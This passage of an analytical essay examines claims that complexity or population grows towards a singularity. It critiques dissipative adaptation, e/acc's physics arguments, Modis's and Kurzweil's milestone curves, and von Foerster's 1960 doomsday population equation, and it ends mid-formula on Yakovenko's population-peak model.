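England's later hypothesis, dissipative adaptation, comes closer to describing a tendency. It concerns matter continually driven by an outside force, such as particles under a flickering light. A cluster of particles has to cross an energy barrier to change shape, and a cluster that happens to absorb energy well from the light crosses more easily. If it then releases that energy as heat, it no longer has enough to cross back. These changes accumulate, and in time the matter may look as though someone had tuned it to the light.

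In England's theory, whether a system ends up in state A or B depends on the energies of the two states, how easily each would revert to the starting point, and how much work the system absorbs on the way. If every path to A absorbs 10kT more work than every path to B, and the other factors are equal, A is e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. If A also lies behind a barrier 10kT higher, the advantage disappears. *the predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts England's derivation but points out that nobody can calculate the reversal factor for something as complicated as a planet. Predicting whether life would arise there would still require working out the chemistry.

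The effect does appear in simple simulations. *Self-Organized Resonance during Search of a Diverse Chemical Space* (Kachman, Owen and England, 2017) simulated reacting particles under a force that oscillated at a fixed frequency. Structures emerged that resonated at that frequency, and the extra work they absorbed helped keep them stable. *Spontaneous Fine-Tuning to Environment in Many-Species Chemical Reaction Networks* (Horowitz and England, 2017) simulated randomly connected chemical networks in which only rare combinations of concentrations could be strongly driven by an outside energy source. Over long periods, the networks drifted towards finely tuned states in which this driving was at an extreme.

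Both results show that matter can come to fit its energy supply without natural selection, but not that it becomes steadily more complex, since a simple structure can resonate as well as an elaborate one. Chemistry World's *Does adaptation lead to a molecular Darwinism?* cautions, based on Horowitz and England's work, that a finely tuned system need not have a function. In a passage quoted by a commenter on the LessWrong essay, England himself warns that dissipation need not keep increasing, and that the most likely result is sometimes "a pile of broken shards rather than a resonantly vibrating goblet".

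Natural selection might provide the steady push that driven matter lacks. De Gioia (2026), in *Natural Selection as a Process That Increases Metabolic Entropy Production*, examined this in a mathematical model of a chemostat, a tank with a constant inflow of nutrient and a constant outflow of used medium. Strains of microbe compete for the nutrient. Once their numbers settle, the entropy they produce by feeding is

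σ = s(J − κC),

where s is the entropy produced per gram eaten, J the supply of nutrient, C the concentration left uneaten and κ the rate at which the outflow removes it. Strains that feed faster displace the others and leave less behind, so C falls and σ rises. The rise is quickest when the strains differ most in how fast they feed.

Selection therefore increases entropy production in this model, provided the microbes' numbers settle much faster than the strains evolve. But σ can never exceed sJ. If the microbes already eat 80% of the supply, further evolution can raise their entropy production by at most a quarter. Unlike the microbes in the tank, a civilisation can look for new supplies, but its growth then depends on how quickly it finds them.

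### Effective accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that wants technology to advance faster and opposes attempts to slow AI. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) set out its physical basis. They take England's work to mean that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They argue that evolution is a special case of this tendency, and that intelligence is a version of it that works over shorter times. In their view, states and companies are larger organisms that compete for resources, and capitalism is a form of intelligence that directs resources to the most useful of these organisms.

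From this they conclude that governments should leave new technologies to the market, because central control reduces the variety that lets a system adapt. The movement aims to speed adaptation towards its "asymptotic limit", which the notes call the technocapital singularity.

In England's theory, "exponentially" describes how much more probable one outcome is than another, not how fast anything grows. An outcome could be a billion times more probable than the alternative and still take longer than the age of the universe to occur. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* gives no rate or date for the technocapital singularity. An asymptotic limit, unlike a finite-time singularity, need not have a date.

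England's theory also fails when extended from driven particles to the universe. It assumes that an outside force supplies energy and that the surroundings absorb heat. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* points out that no known outside force drives the universe. The Earth meets both assumptions, but so does Mercury, which is lifeless even though it absorbs and re-emits roughly as much solar energy in total.

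If the universe favoured whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes. Burning a kilogram of sugar at room temperature produces about 4 × 10^27 units of entropy, measured in Boltzmann's constant. Dropping it into a black hole of ten solar masses produces about 10^48, more than a hundred billion billion times as much. The LessWrong essay makes a similar comparison with multiplying bacteria and concludes that life contributes very little to the universe's entropy. Chaisson's data do not support the movement either. He finds no sign in them of a principle of maximum entropy production, and says that too much energy destroys a system as surely as too little.

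The economic part of the argument does not depend on this physics. Companies compete, and some are better than others at finding useful technologies. Whether markets manage AI better than governments is a question for economics and politics, and the behaviour of particles under a flickering light does not help answer it. A physical tendency towards growth would not make growth desirable, either. England is more guarded than his followers. Nautilus' *How do you say life in physics* (2016) reports that he avoids words such as "consciousness" as too loaded, while the e/acc notes describe consciousness as a phase transition that greater scale can bring about.

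### Functional information

A more recent proposal replaces energy with selection. The astrobiologist Michael Wong, the mineralogist Robert Hazen and colleagues put it forward in 2023, in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. They use a measure called functional information:

I = −log₂ F,

where F is the fraction of all possible arrangements that perform a given function at least as well as the one in question. If one random RNA strand in a thousand billion grips a certain molecule tightly enough, such a strand has about 40 bits of functional information. Their proposed law holds that functional information increases when many different arrangements of a system undergo selection for one or more functions. They mean it to cover minerals and stars as well as living things, since some arrangements of atoms last longer than others.

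Functional information comes close to Kurzweil's idea of order as fitness for a purpose, but someone could, in principle, calculate it. It also avoids the kettle problem, because wasting power doesn't increase a kettle's functional information. But an observer has to choose the function, and the same RNA strand may score 40 bits for binding one molecule and almost nothing for binding another. For a cell or an economy, nobody can list the possible arrangements or count those that work.

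The evolutionary biologist Michael Lynch attacks the idea more directly in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), arguing that there is no evidence that natural selection relentlessly drives organisms towards greater complexity, and plenty of evidence to the contrary. Tapeworms, for instance, have lost their gut. Supporters of the law could answer that it predicts better function, not more parts, and that a tapeworm may function better without a gut. That defence is reasonable, but it means the law does not predict ever greater complexity in the ordinary sense.

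Even where functional information does rise, the law does not give a rate. Suppose a chemist tests random RNA strands and keeps the best one found so far. After a thousand trials, the best strand will typically be about one in a thousand, which corresponds to about 10 bits of functional information. After a million trials it will have about 20 bits, and after a billion about 30. If the number of trials per day is constant, the gain in bits keeps slowing, and a steady gain requires exponentially more trials. Evolution and engineering do better because they build on partial successes, but how much better depends on how often one improvement makes another possible.

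Growth could therefore slow, hold steady or accelerate without breaking the proposed law. The second law of thermodynamics does not determine the speed either. As Chaisson writes, thermodynamics "tells us what can happen and not what does happen". Kurzweil's premise that better tools speed up each stage of evolution needs separate evidence, and he offers the historical pattern of shrinking intervals between the milestones on his charts.

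## Do the milestones of history point to a peak or to a singularity?

Modis and Kurzweil both base their forecasts on the shrinking intervals between historical milestones, and they use largely the same list of events. By Modis's dates, 400,000 years separate the domestication of fire from the appearance of *Homo sapiens*, while only 28 years separate the Internet from the arrival of AI. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) compiled 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet and concluded that the pace of change had peaked around 1990. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil plotted the data behind those milestones in several ways and took them as evidence that a singularity was approaching.

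### From thirteen lists to one curve

Modis began with thirteen lists of major events, which together contained 302 dates. They included the astronomer Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, timelines from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the American Museum of Natural History, a list by the biochemist Paul Boyer, and one by Modis himself. He sorted the dates into time buckets that grow wider towards the past, sized so that each held one cluster of dates. The peak of each cluster became a "canonical" milestone. Milestone 26, for example, is dated 1900 and combines modern physics, radio, electricity, the car and the aeroplane.

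Using buckets of this shape, with one milestone in each, almost guarantees that the milestones crowd towards the present. Modis responds that he based the buckets on clusters he saw after plotting the dates on ordinary scales with buckets of many sizes.

To give each milestone a number, he defined its importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important. If I is their shared importance and ΔT the wait until the next milestone, the gain in complexity is

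ΔC = I/ΔT.

With I set to 1, a wait of 100 years gives a gain of 0.01 and a wait of 50 years gives 0.02. The last milestone's gain cannot be calculated until another milestone follows it, so 28 milestones give 27 gains.

Modis plotted the gains against milestone number rather than calendar date, because on a calendar the curve would be flat for billions of years and then almost vertical. He fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped slope of a logistic curve, which also starts out nearly exponential.

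The bell curve fitted somewhat better. Its chi-squared, a standard measure of misfit, was 20.2, against 28.3 for the exponential. Modis converted these to confidence levels of 70% and 30%. Each level is the probability that the data would deviate at least this much from the curve if the curve were correct, not the probability that the curve is correct. Both curves are acceptable on this test.

Even so, an improvement of 8 for one extra parameter would be good evidence for the bell curve if the error bars were reliable. Modis took the error bars from the spread of dates within each cluster. But the milestones of the last hundred years had only one entry each, so he gave them the average error, a choice he calls arbitrary. The curves differ much only in that part of the chart. Modis wrote in 2022 that they describe the data about equally well except for the latest value. That value comes from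 the 45-year wait between the milestone for nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor and the one for the Internet. On the exponential curve, the wait would be 29 years.

### Why the exponential has an end date

On the exponential curve, each milestone adds 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, so each wait is 2.13 times shorter. The wait after the Internet milestone of 1995 should be 13.4 years, the next 6.3, then 3.0, 1.4 and so on. As in Chalmers's example of ever-faster machines, the endless series has a finite total:

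13.4 × (1 + 1/2.13 + 1/2.13² + …) ≈ 13.4 × 1.89 ≈ 25 years.

Infinitely many milestones would therefore arrive by about 2021. The same calculation works from any point on the curve, since the time left is always 1.89 times the current wait between milestones. The number of milestones per year is 1.89 divided by the years left, so it grows hyperbolically. Waits that shrink exponentially with milestone number thus lead to a singularity at a finite date.

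Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, used this against the exponential. By 2022 it would bring a new milestone every six days, and within another year an infinite amount of change. It put the next five milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, while the bell curve put the next three in 2033, 2078 and 2146. (The 2002 paper gave 2038 for the first of these, because it added the 38-year wait to 2000 instead of 1995.)

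Kurzweil's own forecasts follow a different rule, the law of accelerating returns, under which growth rates rise exponentially but stay finite. Kurzweil (2001) expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2001. A pace that doubles every decade would produce that much, since ten years at twice the 2001 pace, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times add up to 20,460 years.

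*Appendix L*, a critique of *The Singularity Is Near*, discusses another of Kurzweil's illustrations, which does reach infinity if extended. He claims that the achievements of the twentieth century would fit into 20 years at the pace of 2000, then into 14 years, then into 7. If the periods kept halving after the 14 years, they would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028. Since Kurzweil denies that anything measurable becomes infinite, he too must expect the pattern on his milestone charts to break before it reaches infinity.

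### The 2026 list, worked by hand

Modis has since narrowed his list to human history. The 2026 article by Modis has 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI, which he dates to 2023. It fits the bell curve

f(x) = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))],

where x is the milestone number, α = 0.8119, M = 0.1849 and the peak x₀ is at 13.71. The table compares this curve with gains calculated directly from his dates. Brackets mark forecasts.

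| No. | Milestone | Year | Wait for the next (years) | 1 ÷ wait | Fitted curve |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | Renaissance, printing press | 1513 | 287 | 0.0035 | 0.0031 |
| 10 | Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 0.0097 | 0.0067 |
| 11 | Modern physics, electricity, car | 1903 | 46 | 0.0217 | 0.0135 |
| 12 | Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 0.0217 | 0.0240 |
| 13 | Internet, genome sequencing | 1995 | 28 | 0.0357 | 0.0346 |
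| 14 | AI, big data, social media | 2023 | (27) | unknown | (0.0370) |
| 15 | Next milestone | (2050) | (35) | unknown | (0.0289) |
| 16 | The one after | (2085) | (57) | unknown | (0.0175) |

Modis reports slightly lower values for the three forecasts, with the same dates. The fit uses 2023 as the end of the interval that began with the Internet, but there is no value for AI itself yet.

The waits between milestones fall from 400,000 years to 28 for the most recent, never getting longer along the way. All thirteen calculated gains lie on the rising side of the curve, so the decline appears only in the extrapolation. The fit predicts a decline because every logistic curve has a bell-shaped slope. On this fit, even the wait after AI would be slightly shorter than the one before it. The first longer wait would begin in 2050, so the intervals would not show a decline until about 2077.

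These dates belong to what *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* calls major milestones, events that appear at least twice among the 128 it collects. When Modis used all 128, the last four waits became 127, 55, 44 and 28 years, so even the tie between the two 46-year waits disappeared. The forecast from all 128 puts the next two milestones in 2052 and 2092.

The dates do show that the acceleration has weakened. On average, each step shortened the wait between milestones by a factor of 2.2, so two average steps would shorten it almost fivefold. The last two steps, from 46 years to 46 and then to 28, shortened it by a factor of only 1.6, the smallest for any two successive steps in the table.

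Weaker acceleration could be followed by a peak or by a steady pace. The three intervals between milestones since 1903 average 40 years. If new milestones kept arriving every 40 years, there would be neither a decline nor a singularity. In 2002, Modis himself remarked that complexity had grown at a "rather constant rate" during the twentieth century. He also traced seven smaller S-shaped rises in the pace of change since the Big Bang, separated by periods when it held roughly steady. All six earlier plateaus ended in another rise, but he expected the seventh to end in a fall because his large curve turns down there.

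Modis reports that the 2026 curve matches the data with an R² of 0.980, where 1 would be perfect. But the first eight gains are all below 0.0011, or about 3% of the largest, so on an ordinary scale they hardly affect the result. In effect, the fit adjusts three parameters to five points. Even so, it puts the wait after modern physics at 74 years, when the actual wait was 46.

A plain exponential fitted to the logarithms of all thirteen gains also has an R² of 0.98, but it gives 29 and 13 years for the last two waits, which were actually 46 and 28 years. Those two waits are most of the evidence that the old acceleration has stopped.

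### What happened in 2023

In 2002, Modis used two curves to forecast how long after the Internet the next milestone would come. The exponential predicted 13 years and the bell curve 38. Modis now counts AI as that milestone, which puts the wait at 28 years, closer to the bell curve's forecast. The exponential also predicted an unlimited number of milestones by 2023, but in 2012 Modis saw no obvious candidate for even the first, and in 2022 he wrote that none had appeared in 25 years. If he is right about what counts as a milestone, the exponential version of the milestone argument has failed.

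The bell curve's error was also serious. The 2002 curve allowed no wait shorter than 37.6 years, the value at its peak, so it ruled out a wait of 28 years. The new fit allows one because its peak is about 41% higher. The peak also moved from just before the Internet milestone, at about 1990, to between the Internet and AI, at about 2015. Revised dates for older milestones may explain some of these changes. Modis considers the old and new results largely compatible and says only that the Internet came slightly before the peak. But another milestone well before 2050 would probably move the peak again.

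The meaning of the curve also changed. In 2002 each value was a gain in complexity, so a peak meant that the world would go on becoming more complex, but more slowly. The 2022 paper treats the same values as complexity itself, in line with its equation C = dS/dt, so the same bell curve forecasts that complexity will fall. The milestone dates don't require this stronger conclusion. The paper's abstract says that the older study had concluded that complexity would soon decrease, but that study had forecast only a decrease in complexity's rate of growth.

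Because the logistic curve is symmetric, it gives stranger forecasts further out. On the 2002 fit, the waits between milestones lengthen as fast as they once shortened, reaching 10,800 years within ten milestones, about as long as the time since the first cities. Modis also inferred from the symmetry that the universe would last roughly another 15 billion years. He could not have tested the second half of the curve, since none of his data come from it.

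### Who decides what counts?

Small changes to the list can reverse the conclusion, and the method gives no way to decide which list is right. If someone adds the first commercial microprocessor, from 1971, to the 2026 list, the waits after 1949 become 22, 24 and 28 years, and the pace of change is already slowing. If they add the smartphone instead, and date it to 2007, the waits become 46, 12 and 16 years, and the recent past looks explosive.

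The dates chosen for the milestones matter almost as much. The Internet shares its milestone with the sequencing of the human genome, which scientists completed in 2003. If that milestone moved from 1995 to 2000, the last two waits would change from 46 and 28 years to 51 and 23. Modis dates a milestone to when society began to feel its impact, which is sensible but leaves room for judgement. AI, for example, had been a field of research for more than sixty years by 2023.

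The original lists were weakest on recent history, the period that matters most to the forecast. Of the twelve compiled by other people, only Sagan's covered the twentieth century, and Modis included a list of his own partly to fill that gap. Sagan compressed the history of the universe into one year, so each second of his calendar represents about 475 years. His last eleven entries, from the first Egyptian and Sumerian dynasties to the present, fall roughly one second apart. Read literally, his list shows no acceleration in almost 5,000 years. Modis noticed this and attributed it to the calendar format. In 2012 he listed further weaknesses, including dates he had supplied himself and a timeline a biology professor had posted online for a class.

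For the 2025 update, Modis checked and edited 25 milestones from ChatGPT, added them to his list, and emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. Four scientists, two of them laureates, looked at the list and each suggested one or two additions. He consulted more widely than before, but people who start from an existing list tend to correct it rather than replace it. The older lists predate the AI of 2023, so its place among the milestones depends on Modis, ChatGPT and these four scientists.

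It was also unclear beforehand what would count as success. In 2022, Modis suggested that the 2033 milestone might be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering, together with a human mission to Mars. He thought some scientists might prefer the two undated future milestones on Boyer's list, which were the devastation of other species and the environment by human activity and then the disappearance of humans. With candidates this varied, a forecaster can usually find an event that qualifies.

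### Do recent events only look larger?

Modis raised this objection himself in an afterthought to the 2012 chapter. An acquaintance had told him that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years. He concluded that the exponential pattern could be explained by this alone: people know more about recent events and forget older ones.

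If historians remember one great event from about 1,600 years ago, one from 800 years ago, and others from 400, 200 and 100 years ago, their milestones will get closer together towards the present even if great events have always happened at the same rate. Historians in the year 1500 who remembered events in the same way would have seen milestones get closer together towards 1500.

The 2025 paper replies that if only a handful of events are chosen from 700,000 years, they are likely to remain important. It adds that the fit depends mostly on the six most recent milestones, starting with the Renaissance, and that people are unlikely to have forgotten any event of that importance from so short a period. People also recognised the importance of most of these milestones immediately, and that of nuclear energy even before it arrived.

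This is a fair answer about forgotten events, but the list may also include recent events that will later seem minor. If future historians drop the Internet, the wait from the transistor to AI becomes 74 years, longer than the 46 before it, and the peak has already passed. If they drop AI instead, the length of the wait after the Internet is still unknown. This objection weakens Kurzweil's case most, because he needs the acceleration to be real, but Modis also needs it for the rising side of his bell curve.

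The assumption that all milestones are equally important causes a similar problem. By Modis's formula, the Internet added about 165 times as much complexity as agriculture and the first cities, because the next milestone followed 165 times sooner. He defends the assumption as an approximation, since every event on the list transformed human life. But modest errors in it change the conclusion. If the Internet was half as important as the transistor and the events grouped with it, its complexity gain falls from 0.036 to 0.018, below those of the two milestones before it, and the peak has passed. If it was twice as important, the gain is 0.071 and the curve is still climbing steeply.

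Under the formula, the complexity an event adds also depends on when the next event occurs. If AI had arrived in 2033, as forecast, the Internet would have added 0.026 instead of 0.036, even if nothing about the Internet before 2023 had been different. The formula measures the time between chosen events, and converting that time into complexity requires already knowing how much each event mattered.

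### Panov and Korotayev

A second list might show how much depends on Modis's choices. The physicist Alexander Panov compiled one in Moscow at almost the same time, from different sources and without knowing of Modis's work. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, compares the two. Between about 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov seven, and their dates match only loosely. Yet when Korotayev plotted the number of milestones per year, both lists followed nearly the same hyperbola:

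- Modis's list: rate = 2.054/(2029 − t)
- Panov's list: rate = 1.886/(2027 − t)

Here t is the calendar year. Both fits have an R² of about 0.999. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their milestones, and that he took their work seriously only after finding this agreement. He also notes that Kurzweil, who plotted the time between milestones instead of their rate, seems not to have recognised that his curve was hyperbolic.

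The agreement is less impressive than it looks. Suppose each milestone is between half and a tenth as far from the end date as the one before it. Each wait then takes up between 50% and 90% of the time left, so the rate is always between 1.1 and 2 divided by the time left. On a chart that spans eight or nine powers of ten, any such list will lie very close to a hyperbola. Korotayev's article similarly warns that the correlation in its separate fit to events after the Big Bang (R² = 0.999996) "seems too good" and follows from the way the rate is defined. This warning also applies to the lists from Earth, but less strongly, because their end date has to come from the fit.

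That end date depends mostly on the last few milestones, because moving it by a decade barely changes its distance from an event a million years ago. It also depends on the method, since Modis's exponential ends around 2021 and Korotayev's hyperbola in 2029, although both start from the same 28 milestones. If memory alone caused the crowding, the curve should reach infinity at about the time the lists were compiled, in 2002 or 2003. The fitted dates are about 25 years later, which suggests that memory may not be the whole explanation. But 25 years is shorter than the last wait on Modis's list, so we cannot tell from the lists whether memory explains all of the crowding.

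Taken literally, the hyperbola for Modis's list implies new milestones around 2012, 2020 and 2024, with the rest falling in the five years after that. Korotayev does not expect this. He reads the end date as a sign that the old pattern is about to give way to a different one, and believes a slowdown began decades ago, citing research on falling rates of economic and technological growth.

He is right that the pattern cannot continue up to 2029, but that does not determine what will replace it. The rate of change could fall, settle at today's level, or keep rising more gently. Evidence for a fall has to come from something other than the lists of milestones.

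### What follows a break in the trend?

Modis cites a 2011 paper by Christopher Magee and Tessaleno Devezas, *How many singularities are near and how will they disrupt human history?*, as support for his conclusion that the acceleration will give way to a decline. The paper looked at profound social changes over shorter timescales. Fewer events in a shorter record will have been forgotten, but someone still has to decide which changes were profound.

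In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, LePoire accepts that the rate of change appears to have grown hyperbolically and expects the trend to break at an inflection point. The title refers to an early nuclear physics experiment in which researchers brought two halves of a plutonium core as close together as they dared. LePoire thinks society may be similarly testing how close it can get to the end date without harm.

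LePoire compares this pattern with fundamental physics, among other examples. Discoveries in each branch of physics followed an S-shaped curve, as did discoveries across all the branches together, which came fastest in the early and middle twentieth century. Research then became more complicated and expensive, while theories that unified several forces made much of physics simpler to describe. A slowdown in discovery can therefore leave one part of a system simpler and another more complex, which a single falling curve cannot represent. LePoire expects progress to continue after the inflection point, perhaps with less strain, because people would have more time to test new technologies and deal with their side effects.

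He also asks what determines when the break comes. He suggests that the acceleration of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries might have ended earlier if the Earth had formed no coal or oil, and that more energy might have allowed one more step. On this view, the date depends on resources and on how societies respond to their limits, and a list of milestones includes neither. Korotayev's main reason for expecting a turning point also does not depend on the lists. World population followed an equation of the same form for centuries, with almost the same end date, and departed from it in the early 1970s.

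## Why did population growth point to a singularity in 2026, and what happened?

Population is a better test of hyperbolic growth than a list of milestones, because demographers at least agree on what they are counting. In 1960, three researchers in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois published an equation in which world population reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. When that day came, about 8.3 billion people were alive. Yet the equation had matched many centuries of data, and for about thirty years after 1960 it was more accurate than professional demographers' forecasts.

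### The doomsday equation

Biologists usually expect crowding to slow growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they run short of food and space, and their numbers then level off along a logistic curve. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, argued that people are different because they communicate. They can form "coalitions", until the whole population acts like a single player in a game against nature. A larger population might then deal better with hazards, live better and grow faster. To express this, they let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

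dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k).

If k is 1, this is the hyperbolic law, with an exponent of 2. They left k open and let the data decide. A search of the literature gave them 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958, after they had dropped those that seemed to copy one another. The best fit was

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the calendar year. The estimates typically differed from this curve by about 7%.

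In 1960, 66.87 years remained until the predicted singularity. Raising 66.87 to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives a population of 2.8 billion. In 2023, 3.87 years remained, and the same calculation gives 47 billion.

| Year | Equation (billions) | Actual (billions) | Growth rate in the equation (% a year) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
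| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.0 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 | 14 |
| 2023 | 46.9 | 8.1 | 26 |

The last column shows that the equation had to fail well before 2026. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America with one of the highest birth rates ever recorded, grew by about 4% a year in the mid-twentieth century. The equation implies that the whole world would have been growing faster than that by about 2002. By 12 November 2026 there would have been about 62 trillion people, each with 2.2 square metres of land. This is why von Foerster and colleagues wrote that our descendants would not starve but be "squeezed to death".

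The exact day, 13 November, was a joke. It was von Foerster's birthday, and the fit had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's papers, writes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that the joke confused even von Foerster. He wrote a withering reply to one letter in *Science* before learning that the letter was also in jest.

### What happened

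Demographers attacked the paper at once. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) quotes one of them, Harold Dorn, who wrongly predicted two years later that the paper would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". The economist Javier Birchenall looked back at the paper in *Science* in October 2026, and Nautilus' *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth’s Population Would Reach Infinity* (2026) quotes his finding that conventional projections "repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s", while the hyperbola did better.

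For most of that time, the actual population exceeded the equation's prediction. It was still slightly ahead in 1994, according to the mathematician Brad Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says it fell behind from about 1993, a small difference because the curves cross at about that point. But the growth rate had already begun to fall in the 1960s, a quarter of a century before the population dropped below the prediction. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, quoted in the Slovenian article *Konec sveta bo nastopil 13. novembra 2026*, says that von Foerster's picture was right just as it was ceasing to apply.

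Von Foerster and colleagues had wanted a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population steady, and calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. SciTechDaily reports that the world's birth rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level. The population is still growing because death rates have fallen too, and because the large generations born earlier are having children.

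Birchenall does not fault the mathematics. In his view, the mistake was to treat a temporary demographic pattern as a timeless law. An observer in 200 BCE who extended the trends of the Neolithic would have expected today's population by the year 1000. To show that the error works in both directions, he offers a doomsday of his own. If the whole world shrank by 0.77% a year, as Japan does through its excess of deaths over births, the planet would be empty on 5 May 3108. (A constant decline at that rate would in fact leave about two million people in 3108, so his calculation must include some further assumption.)

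In Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht*, he extends the warning to AI, saying that current rates of progress may be real and important without inevitably leading to endlessly accelerating growth. The caution is sound, but it applies equally to anyone who extends a recent slowdown, because knowing which trends will last requires knowing what drives them.

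### More people, more ideas, more people

The "coalitions" of 1960 were a suggestion, not a worked-out mechanism. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Suppose that N people farm a fixed amount of land and produce

Y = AN^α,

where A is the level of technology and α is less than 1, so each extra farmer adds less to the harvest than the one before. Following the economist Thomas Malthus, suppose also that population rises whenever output per person is above subsistence and falls whenever it is below. Technology then determines how many people the land supports. If α is two-thirds, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.

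Kremer then assumed that each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people therefore improve technology twice as fast, at a rate gN, where g is a constant. Population grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology, so

dN/dt = gN²/(1 − α).

This is hyperbolic growth, derived from assumptions about farming and invention. Kremer compared it with population estimates going back a million years and found that, for most of that time, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the population.

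He also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated populations that had been in contact. By about 1500, the largest of these regions, Eurasia with Africa, had the most advanced technology and the densest population. The Americas came next, then Australia, then Tasmania, and the few people on tiny Flinders Island had died out. The model predicts this order. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in climate and in the plants and animals available for farming.

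In this loop, people produce ideas, and ideas allow more people to live. The second step stopped working when parents no longer had more children as they became richer. As the Tiroler Tageszeitung reports, Dalkhat Ediev, a demographer at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis in Austria, told the news agency APA that the fast growth of recent centuries came mostly from falling mortality, especially among children. Once few children died, that source of growth was nearly used up. Family size then fell as well, and in surveys almost everywhere, people now say they want about two children. Women had about five on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two today.

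World population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half, as the economist David Roodman (2020) notes in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an essay for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Better technology now mostly raises income per person instead of the number of people. In the fuller version of Kremer's model, population growth slows once incomes are high enough. The first half of the loop may still work, in which case a population that has stopped accelerating still produces ideas, but no longer at an ever-increasing rate.

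### Later dates for the singularity

Some physicists still predicted a singularity, but at a later date. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted a simple power law to United Nations estimates for the years 0 to 1998, let the date of the singularity vary, and got 2078. When they added waves that grow shorter as the singularity approaches, the best fit moved to 2056, with a second solution at 2079. Physicists have found the same wave pattern in cracking materials and, more controversially, in stock markets before a crash.

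To test how stable the result was, they repeated the fit on eight versions of the data, most made by dropping a few of the earliest or latest points. Seven versions agreed reasonably well, but the one that stopped in 1970 did not. The published date of 2052, plus or minus 10 years, came from the seven that agreed.

That margin is too narrow. It measures how much the estimated date changed between heavily overlapping sets of data, with few points to fit seven adjustable parameters. It leaves out uncertainty about the form of the curve, even though the simple power law gives a date of 2078, well outside the margin. Johansen and Sornette also warn that all population figures for past centuries come from statistical models, which limits how precisely anyone can date a singularity from them.

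They found a similar date, 2053, in two centuries of the Dow Jones share index, after rejecting most of their fits because the parameters looked implausible. The curve that gave this date put the index at 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and at 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 36,000 in late 2021 and was still below 50,000 at the end of 2025.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They compare this growth to a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster until friction stops it. They take the slowdown to mean that humanity is already entering the transition to a new regime. This may be right, but if growth can slow for eighty years and still count as the approach to a singularity in 2052, hardly any population data could count against the forecast.

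A more direct check is to track one divided by the growth rate, which falls in a straight line on a hyperbola and reaches zero at the singularity. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska, 2025) applied this test to 206 population figures covering 12,000 years. The value followed the doomsday pattern for about 290 years of the industrial era, but has risen for the past six decades. It was 48 years in 1968, when annual growth was 2.1%, and is about 114 years today, with growth just under 0.9%. Under the 1960 equation, it would now be almost zero.

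### A peak in 2030?

In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (2025), the physicist Victor Yakovenko also finds that the hyperbola describes only the industrial era. He combined historical estimates from 10,000 BCE with World Bank counts up to 2023 and plotted one divided by the population, which falls in a straight line when growth is hyperbolic. Growth was exponential until about 3000 BCE and then gradually accelerated. Around 1700 the line became four times steeper, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, carbon dioxide in the atmosphere rose in proportion to the population.

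The change around 1700 brought the projected singularity eleven centuries closer. The curve that fits the data up to 1700 has its singularity in 3130, while the new line reaches zero in 2030, close to the date predicted in 1960. Von Foerster and colleagues had claimed that Elizabeth I of England could have predicted doomsday to within 110 years from the evidence of her time. On Yakovenko's data and curve, a forecaster a century after her would have been wrong by more than a thousand years. One new source of energy caused the shift, and nothing in the earlier data indicated that it was coming.

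Yakovenko then replaces the singularity with a peak. Close to 2030, his curve is approximately

N = C / √((2030 − t)² + τ²),

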